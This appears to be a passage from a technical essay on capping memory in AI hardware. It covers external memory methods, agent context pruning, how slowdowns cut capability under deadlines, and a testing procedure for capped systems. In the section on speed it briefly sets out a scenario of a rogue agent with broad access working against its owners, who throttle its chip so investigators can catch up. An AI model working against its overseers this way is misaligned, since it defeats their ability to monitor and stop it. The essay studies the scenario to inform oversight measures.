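The researchers also trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters, a transformer and a Mamba model, to fix a bug in programs of up to 16 files. The transformer did better on small programs when it learned from a real coding agent. Mamba did better on programs larger than those in training, provided it had learned to run the code, change a few files and run it again. It failed on large programs if it had learned to print all the files and then make every change at once.

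The training examples for the arithmetic and logic tasks included every step of the procedure. These experiments therefore show that external memory lets a model carry out a known procedure for much longer, but not whether it helps a model find one.

### Searching a long input instead of reading it

A similar method works for general-purpose models. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it into the model's context. The model receives only basic information about the input, such as its length and how to access it. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send pieces to another copy of itself or to a smaller model. The answers are stored in new variables, and only the beginning of anything the code prints enters the model's context.

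The researchers tested this with GPT-5, which can read 272,000 tokens at once, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the pieces.

| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Repeated summaries | Keyword search | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 70.5 | 51.0 | 91.3 |
| Questions about program code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 22.0 | 62.0 |
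| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 58.0 |

*Scores out of 100.*

On the document questions, external memory made up for a context that was too short. GPT-5 alone scored zero because the input didn't fit. The recursive version scored 91.3 at an average cost of $0.99 per question. That is less than the $1.50 to $2.75 that Zhang and colleagues estimate for reading all the documents with GPT-5-mini alone. The comparison with summaries is a little unfair, because the researchers saved money by using GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, to write them.

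A plain file worked just as well for these questions. OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94.0 with GPT-5 when the documents were in a file it could search. But it scored only 4.8 on finding pairs, where almost every entry matters and a search can't pick out a few relevant lines. The input for that task would have fitted into GPT-5's context eight times, so lack of space wasn't the problem. The recursive model did better because it could divide the work into many small questions and combine the answers with code.

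### Keeping facts outside the model

External memory can also hold facts that would otherwise take up weights. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large-scale example, RETRO. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens and, for each chunk, looks up similar passages in a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 10 milliseconds. It then uses these passages, and the text that followed them, to predict the next chunk. With about 7 billion parameters, RETRO predicted the text in the Pile, a standard test collection, about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters.

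Retrieval saved RETRO accelerator memory but not total memory. At 16 bits per weight, RETRO's model takes about 14 GB and GPT-3 about 350 GB. The text in RETRO's database takes about 3.7 TB, even at 17 bits per token. Retrieval on this scale is a good way around a cap on accelerator memory but a poor choice under a cap on total storage. A small database on one subject could still work under a storage cap.

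Borgeaud and colleagues note that larger models do better because they memorize more and do more computation. Retrieval mainly replaces the memorizing. Some of RETRO's advantage came from copying passages that overlapped with the test text.

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced the text database with tables of learned numbers. Their system, DeepSeek's Engram, uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens into row numbers, then fetches those rows. The model compares the rows with the current context and largely ignores them if they don't fit.

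The table rows the model needs depend only on the text, so the system can identify them before the model starts computing. It can then fetch them from host memory while the GPU works on earlier layers. With a table of 100 billion parameters in host memory, the model ran less than 3% slower. By contrast, a system can fetch experts early only by predicting which ones the model will need.

To measure the effect on capability, the researchers trained three models on the same text, each using the same number of parameters per token.

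| Test | Experts only, 26.7B in total | Fewer experts and a 5.7B table, 26.7B in total | Fewer experts and an 18.5B table, 39.5B in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Surprisingly, the table helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses several layers to recognize a phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". A lookup does this at once and leaves those layers free for harder work. The larger table added little, although the researchers think longer training would have helped it.

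They also varied how much of the model they gave to the table. The best results came from giving it 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. With about 60% in the table, the model still matched one that had only experts. At the larger of the two sizes tested, 9.9 billion parameters, this means about 5.3 billion could move out of accelerator memory with no loss in this test. With more than that in the table, the model got worse. They wrote that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime".

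Disks can hold such tables too. In the model that Li ran from a laptop's SSD, the tables take up 114.4 GiB, and the laptop reads only the rows it needs.

### What agents keep and what they drop

The model in an AI agent repeatedly requests actions, such as reading a file or running a test. A program called a harness carries out each action, adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientAgent*, recorded agents fixing real software bugs. An average task took 56 calls to the model and 1.86 million tokens of input, but the agent wrote only 23,000 tokens. The model had already processed 98.1% of the input in the previous call, so a system that keeps the cache between calls avoids processing most of it again.

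Agents can save plans and results in files and reread them later, but the history still grows. The usual remedy is to replace older parts of it with a summary written by a model. Harnesses can also delete all but the most recent tool outputs.

In *Contexture*, Hong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a more selective method. Their system deletes an output when a later action makes it out of date, such as when the agent rereads a file or repeats a test successfully. It waits two rounds before deleting, in case the agent still needs the old version, and requires no extra model calls. Under this rule, 64% of the tokens in the agents' final histories were eligible for deletion.

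The researchers compared the methods with two models and two harnesses, on two sets of long tasks that an agent had solved at least once.

| Method | What leaves the context | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Older history | 8 worse to 6 better |
| AgentDiet | Whatever a model judges unnecessary | 11 worse to 4 better |
| Masking | All but the ten latest tool outputs | 3 to 28 worse |
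| Contexture | Outputs that later actions replaced | 1.4 better on average, 3.7 worse at most |

An average gain of 1.4 points could be chance, but there is no sign that Contexture's deletions did much harm. An agent can therefore work with far less context than it accumulates if the system makes good choices about what to drop. Files make this safer because the agent can reread a file that is no longer in its context.

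Less cache memory mainly made the agents slower. When Hong and colleagues roughly halved the cache space on one GPU, the peak rate of finished tasks fell by about 40%, from 0.59 to 0.35 a minute. In the same set-up with the full cache, managing the context with Contexture allowed 24% more tasks a minute than keeping everything, at the same limit on delays. Better context management could therefore recover some of the speed lost to a cap.

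Writing a summary held up an agent for a median of 91 seconds. Changing the early history also makes the cache for everything after it useless, so the model has to process that text again. In tests by Shao and colleagues, the system could take 96.5% of its input from the cache, but only 51 to 61% when early history was rewritten. Summaries can also lose details. In one recorded task, a model removed the contents of a file that the agent then had to read again.

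### When external memory doesn't help

External memory can make a system worse. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests of recursive language models with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, using 20 problems for each. DeepSeek found a number hidden in a long text every time when it read the text directly, taking 3.6 seconds on average. When the text was stored in a variable and DeepSeek could call copies of itself, it got 85% right and took 89 seconds. When those copies could also call copies, accuracy fell to 70% and the time rose to 344 seconds. In one of these runs, it ignored the text, which contained a made-up "magic number", and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training.

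On the task of classifying and counting entries, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1% doesn't show much, because it scored zero by giving answers in the wrong format. Each test had only 20 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain. All the counting texts were under 66,000 tokens, so a model could already read them, and the extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes.

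Small models gain less because they have to write the searches themselves and are worse at programming. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, which had a context of 32,000 tokens in their tests, struggled with the recursive method for this reason. In the results Wang quotes from their work, the method raised its score on the counting task from 0 to 24.0%, still below the 44.0% that GPT-5 scored with no external memory. Training on 1,000 examples of the method improved Qwen3-8B's scores by a median of 28%, so some of the weakness came from a lack of training.

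Even a much larger model can be poor at searching. Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, answered 12.7% of the questions using a keyword search over 1,000 documents, while GPT-5 answered 51.0% with the same search and documents. A search returns only what matches the query, and writing a good query often takes some knowledge of the answer.

Dividing up the work can also be the hard part. On a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to break the problems down, the mathematics score rose to 32.0%. The store was the same with and without the hints, so the improvement came from using it better.

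Access to notes, files and search makes up for missing facts much better than for missing skills. A small model can look up the founding year of an obscure museum and copy it into its answer. It can also look up a method for proving a theorem, but it still needs the skill to follow the method and apply it to a new case.

### What the cap has to count

A cap on only accelerator memory or a model's context leaves all these methods available. A cap that includes disks is much stricter, because the text, lookup tables and notes then have to fit in the same limited space as the weights. Even small exceptions matter, though, since one megabyte of writable disk space holds about 250,000 tokens of notes, nearly eight times the length of the 32,000-token answer that didn't fit under the 4 GB cap.

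A network connection is harder to account for. Searching the web gives a system facts, and being able to post text also gives it somewhere to keep notes. If it can send questions to a model on another machine, the local cap hardly matters. Wang ran all the tests on an ordinary laptop without using a GPU, because DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 were running in their providers' data centres. Capping that laptop's memory at a few gigabytes would not have changed the results.

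## Judging the loss: deadlines, cost and a test of the capped system

Many memory caps delay a system's answers without changing them. The loss then depends on when someone needs the answer. A new mathematical proof will be about as useful next month as it is today, but a warning about tomorrow's storm is useful only if it arrives in time to prepare.

### Whether speed is part of capability

Ma and colleagues count speed as part of capability because they think risk grows with both the quality of a system's output and its throughput (tokens produced per unit of time). They consider an AI agent that already has broad access to the computers it runs on and may be working against its owners. Because nobody is sure that it is, shutting down the whole chip would be too drastic, so the owners throttle the chip instead. The agent may then take longer, which gives people a chance to investigate,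 or switch to a weaker model, which reduces the harm it can do.

One reply is that a patient user loses nothing on a task without a deadline. Someone who wants a program written or a molecule designed can leave the slow system running for weeks and get the same result. An operator could also use the strong model only for the few hardest steps and a fast, weak one for the rest.

Both sides are right about the tasks they have in mind. A rogue agent in a monitored data centre must finish before the investigators do. Cogliati worried about what a program could ever do, and a slow program that nobody is watching has no such deadline. A single score can't cover both cases, so anyone judging a cap needs to know what share of tasks the system finishes by each of several deadlines, and what share it finishes eventually.

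### How long the work takes

The laptop that ran a 748-billion-parameter model from its SSD generated about half a token per second. Fifty tokens per second is ordinary for a model that fits on a GPU.

| Tokens to write | At 0.5 tokens a second | At 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (a long solution to one problem) | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| 2 million (a very long agent task) | 46 days | 11 hours |

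A user could submit the single problem in the evening and have the answer the next day. The agent task is harder to wait for, because the user might not discover a mistake in the instructions until six weeks later.

The 46-day figure applies only if the agent writes all 2 million tokens. Published token counts for agents usually include everything the model reads. In one test in *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 2.08 million tokens but wrote only 53,000 of them. Writing 53,000 tokens takes 29 hours at the slow speed and 18 minutes at the fast one.

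The laptop read its longest prompt at about 12 tokens a second. At that rate, reading the other 2.02 million tokens from scratch would add about 46 hours. A system that keeps its KV cache between steps avoids most of this work, but a tight memory cap may leave no room for the cache.

Some tasks require millions of written tokens. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 211 million tokens per task. If it wrote only 1% of those, it wrote 2.1 million tokens per task.

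Ma and colleagues' argument is strongest for a task like "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an agent wrote 2% of those tokens, this would take 3.3 hours at 50 tokens a second but about two weeks at half a token a second. The longer attack would give defenders a much better chance of noticing it.

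### What extra tokens buy

A slower system can't use as many tokens before a fixed deadline. Tests that vary the number of tokens therefore give an idea of how much a slowdown reduces the success rate.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. AISI also estimated the length of the longest short cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If normal hardware has just enough time to process 50 million tokens before a deadline, a machine 20 times slower can process 2.5 million. By these estimates, a cap that slowed the system this much would reduce the longest task the same model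 can reliably finish from 14 hours to 2.

The Decoder reports a similar result from the research group Lyptus. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour cyber tasks with 2 million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with 10 million.

Other kinds of task respond very differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five tests.

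| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

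Larger token budgets improved results on the software tests only a little, partly because the usual budgets were already large. A slow machine with a deadline might fall well below those budgets, where each extra token helps more. On HealthBench, by contrast, models did about as well with 16,000 tokens as with 10 million, so a cap that only slows a system would hardly affect its performance on such questions.

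The larger gains are probably somewhat optimistic because the models could submit many answers and needed only one to be correct. In half of the runs, they also learned whether each answer was right, which real users often can't tell them. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

Extra reasoning eventually stops helping. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), raising an agent's reasoning effort from low to high used about a million extra tokens and increased its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to the maximum used another 800,000 tokens with no measurable improvement.

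Extra time also does little for a model that is too weak for the task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference for two models that failed most of a set of cyber tasks. If a memory cap forces an operator to choose a smaller model, waiting longer may not make up for what that model lacks.

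Cole and colleagues varied the time limit from its full length down to 1/128 of that. Each doubling added about 5 points to the scores of OpenAI's models. For Anthropic's models, it added about 2 points at the shortest limits and 10 at the longest. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. A slowdown can therefore change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

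Halving a model's speed is usually less harmful than halving its time limit. At the longer limits, Anthropic's models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. If a cap halves the model's speed but doesn't slow those commands, the same work takes about one and a half times as long.

### Cost and the number of copies

A slower system costs more to run on hardware rented by the hour. When Yang and Armour kept most of a model's weights in host memory, runs took 7 to 19 times as long, so the same work on that machine would cost 7 to 19 times as much. At the same multiples, an average attempt by Claude Fable 5.2 in OWE-Bench, which cost $105, would cost about $700 to $2,000. That would put off most casual users but not a government or a large criminal group.

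Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) point out in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* that the price per token doesn't give the cost of a finished task, because someone has to pay for the failed runs too. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the user keeps trying until one succeeds, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. For example, if a cap doubles the cost of an attempt and a deadline lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%, the average cost of a success triples.

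A memory cap can also reduce how many copies of a model run at once. A B300 chip can hold Qwen3-4B at 4 bits with caches for about 60 answers of 32,000 tokens, but for only four if it has 24 GB of memory. Long answers have a similar effect even without a cap. In Yang and Armour's tests, the number of answers in progress fell to 19–37% of its initial level as the answers grew, and energy use per token rose two- to fivefold.

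The number of copies matters a lot if the fear is that AI systems will do the work of thousands of people, but much less if one copy could do the damage. Extra copies are also a poor substitute for longer runs. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, submitting whichever half-length run did better on the tests the agent could see. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average.

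### Testing a capped system

A fair test of a cap has to look for the best that anyone can do under it. It could go as follows:

1. List every store the system can reach, including registers, caches, accelerator memory, host memory, disks, connected devices and the network.
2. Apply the cap, and record how much of each store the system actually uses.
3. Give skilled programmers time to retune the software, and let them choose another model, precision or way of managing the cache.
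4. Measure the success rate without a time limit, and then with deadlines of, say, an hour, a day and a month.
5. Run the same tasks on an uncapped system.
6. Repeat the test every few months with the latest models.

No test can run forever, so a test "without a time limit" has to run until more time stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues treat a success rate as nearly flat when it grows by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points.

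Testers may not have to wait months for results. If the cap changes only the speed, they can run the same model on fast hardware, record its tokens and the time its commands take, and calculate when the capped machine would have finished. But the deadline they give the agent can affect its score. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design, even though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. To simulate a machine ten times slower with a ten-day deadline, testers should tell the agent it has about one day.

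The uncapped system needs enough memory and time that neither affects its score. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, the developers set limits this way, by first running the tasks with far more resources than necessary.

Repeating the test matters because newer models make better use of large token budgets. On AISI's cyber tasks, progress over the past year was about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Testing only under short deadlines would therefore underestimate how quickly a capped system is catching up.

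### Mistakes that give the wrong answer

A cap looks more effective than it is when it is tested with software written for the uncapped machine. Signs of this are that the program moves far more data than theory requires, or that a few weeks of reprogramming recover much of the lost speed. Using unadapted software may explain part of the 80% loss that Ma and colleagues simulated with a smaller cache.

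An agent's own habits can cause the same problem. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a statistics task on which some models began by installing a standard set of large software packages. Under a tight memory limit, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves instead. A tester should therefore tell the agent how much memory it has.

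The way testers enforce a limit also affects the results. When Anthropic stopped programs as soon as they exceeded their memory allowance, 5.8% of attempts ended in technical errors, compared with 0.5% with no limit. Removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 percentage points, partly because there were fewer crashes and partly because agents used methods that need a lot of memory. On a second programming test, five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.5 points.

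Keeping the same model for every test also exaggerates the loss when another model does better under the cap. When Yang and Armour raised the limit on answer length from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from last of four models to first on the 2026 AIME problems. A tester who chose a model at one limit could easily have the wrong one at another.

A timeout is especially easy to mistake for inability. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower with one harness than with another, but the gap closed when both had more time. If many failures occur exactly at the time limit, the tester should extend the limit and see how many become successes.

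Some capped systems won't recover even with extra time. Qwen3-8B, for example, almost never recovered from going in circles when its cache was badly shrunken. Timeouts can also be rare. Only 3.8% of runs in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reached the five-hour limit.

Leaving out a disk or a network connection, by contrast, makes a cap look weaker than it would be if it covered everything. For example, a tester who counted only the 24 GB of memory in Li's laptop would overlook the 338 GiB of weights on its SSD. The simplest check is to disconnect each uncounted store and repeat the test. If the system stops working, the store was part of its memory.

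The three caps below show how the procedure works with the evidence available now. No one has run the full test on any of them, so the percentages are rough judgments.

### Half the registers

If a regulator halves the registers in each compute block of a GPU, from 65,536 to 32,768, and changes nothing else, the system can still use its shared memory, caches, accelerator memory, host memory and disks. The same model still fits, so there is no need for a smaller one.

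Programmers would retune the software with smaller tiles, fewer threads or more spilling. In theory, halving the fastest memory increases the minimum data traffic of a matrix multiplication by 41%. A well-written program that spent all its time on this traffic would take 41% longer, so a ten-hour job would take about 14 hours. Most programs also spend time on other things, and newer chips do part of the matrix multiplication in tensor memory, which this cap doesn't limit.

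Without a time limit, the success rate should stay the same. With a tight deadline, taking 41% longer lowers the success rate about half as much as halving the time limit would. Based on Cole and colleagues' figures, that is a loss of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points on long engineering tasks.

The capped system is somewhat slower but can do all the same tasks. We are about 99% confident that no task becomes impossible, and about 80% confident that a retuned system takes less than twice as long. The second figure is lower because nobody seems to have measured a language model on a GPU with half its registers.

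### 24 GB of accelerator memory per device

This cap leaves host memory, disks and other devices uncounted, so the result depends on what else the operator has.

The cap does little to limit an AI system if its operator can connect enough devices. GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model, takes up 306 GiB in the form that Yang and Armour tested. Its weights would fit on 14 devices, and a few more would hold the cache. The operator would pay for extra hardware and fast connections, but the model and its answers would stay the same.

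An operator with a single device must choose between a small model and a slow one. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, uses 20.1 GiB at 4 bits, which leaves about 2 GiB for everything else. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, models that fit on one gaming GPU were 6 to 12 months behind the best models.

The alternative is to offload a larger model. Its success rate without a time limit should hardly change, since Yang and Armour found no clear loss of accuracy with most of the weights in host memory. A deadline would lower it a lot, because running 7 to 19 times slower is like halving the available time about three or four times. At 5 points per halving, a system like GPT-6 Astra would lose about 14 to 21 of the 44 points it scored on OWE-Bench. The loss would be smaller if many commands ran at full speed.

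The cap makes a lone device much slower, or leaves it with a weaker model, but hardly limits an operator with many devices. Confidence is about 95% in the claim about the operator with many devices, and about 85% that a lone device with plenty of host memory or disk space could eventually finish nearly all the same tasks. Few people have run long agent tasks at such low speeds, and a job that takes months has more chances to go wrong.

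### 8 MiB of total storage

Here the cap covers everywhere the machine can store data. The machine must also have no network connection and no way to attach a disk. The weights, program, cache and any notes then share 8 MiB, which can hold at most about 17 million parameters at 4 bits each.

Retuning and a free choice of model help an operator little. The smallest of the 86 models that Yang and Armour tested has 800 million parameters, which at 4 bits each would take up 400 MB, 48 times the limit. A model that fits within the limit can write simple stories, and small conventional programs can play chess or do exact arithmetic, but no known model that small can do the work of a general assistant.

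Deadlines hardly matter in this case. Such a small model would fit into a modern GPU's cache and could run very fast. Extra time can't supply facts that the machine has no room to store, and it doesn't seem to help much with tasks far beyond a model's ability.

The cap makes most of what current AI systems do impossible. Confidence in this is about 99% for today's models and about 95% for any that developers are likely to build in the next three years. Confidence that no program that fits under the cap could ever be dangerous is perhaps 70%, because nobody knows how little memory good reasoning takes. All three figures apply only if the machine stays disconnected.
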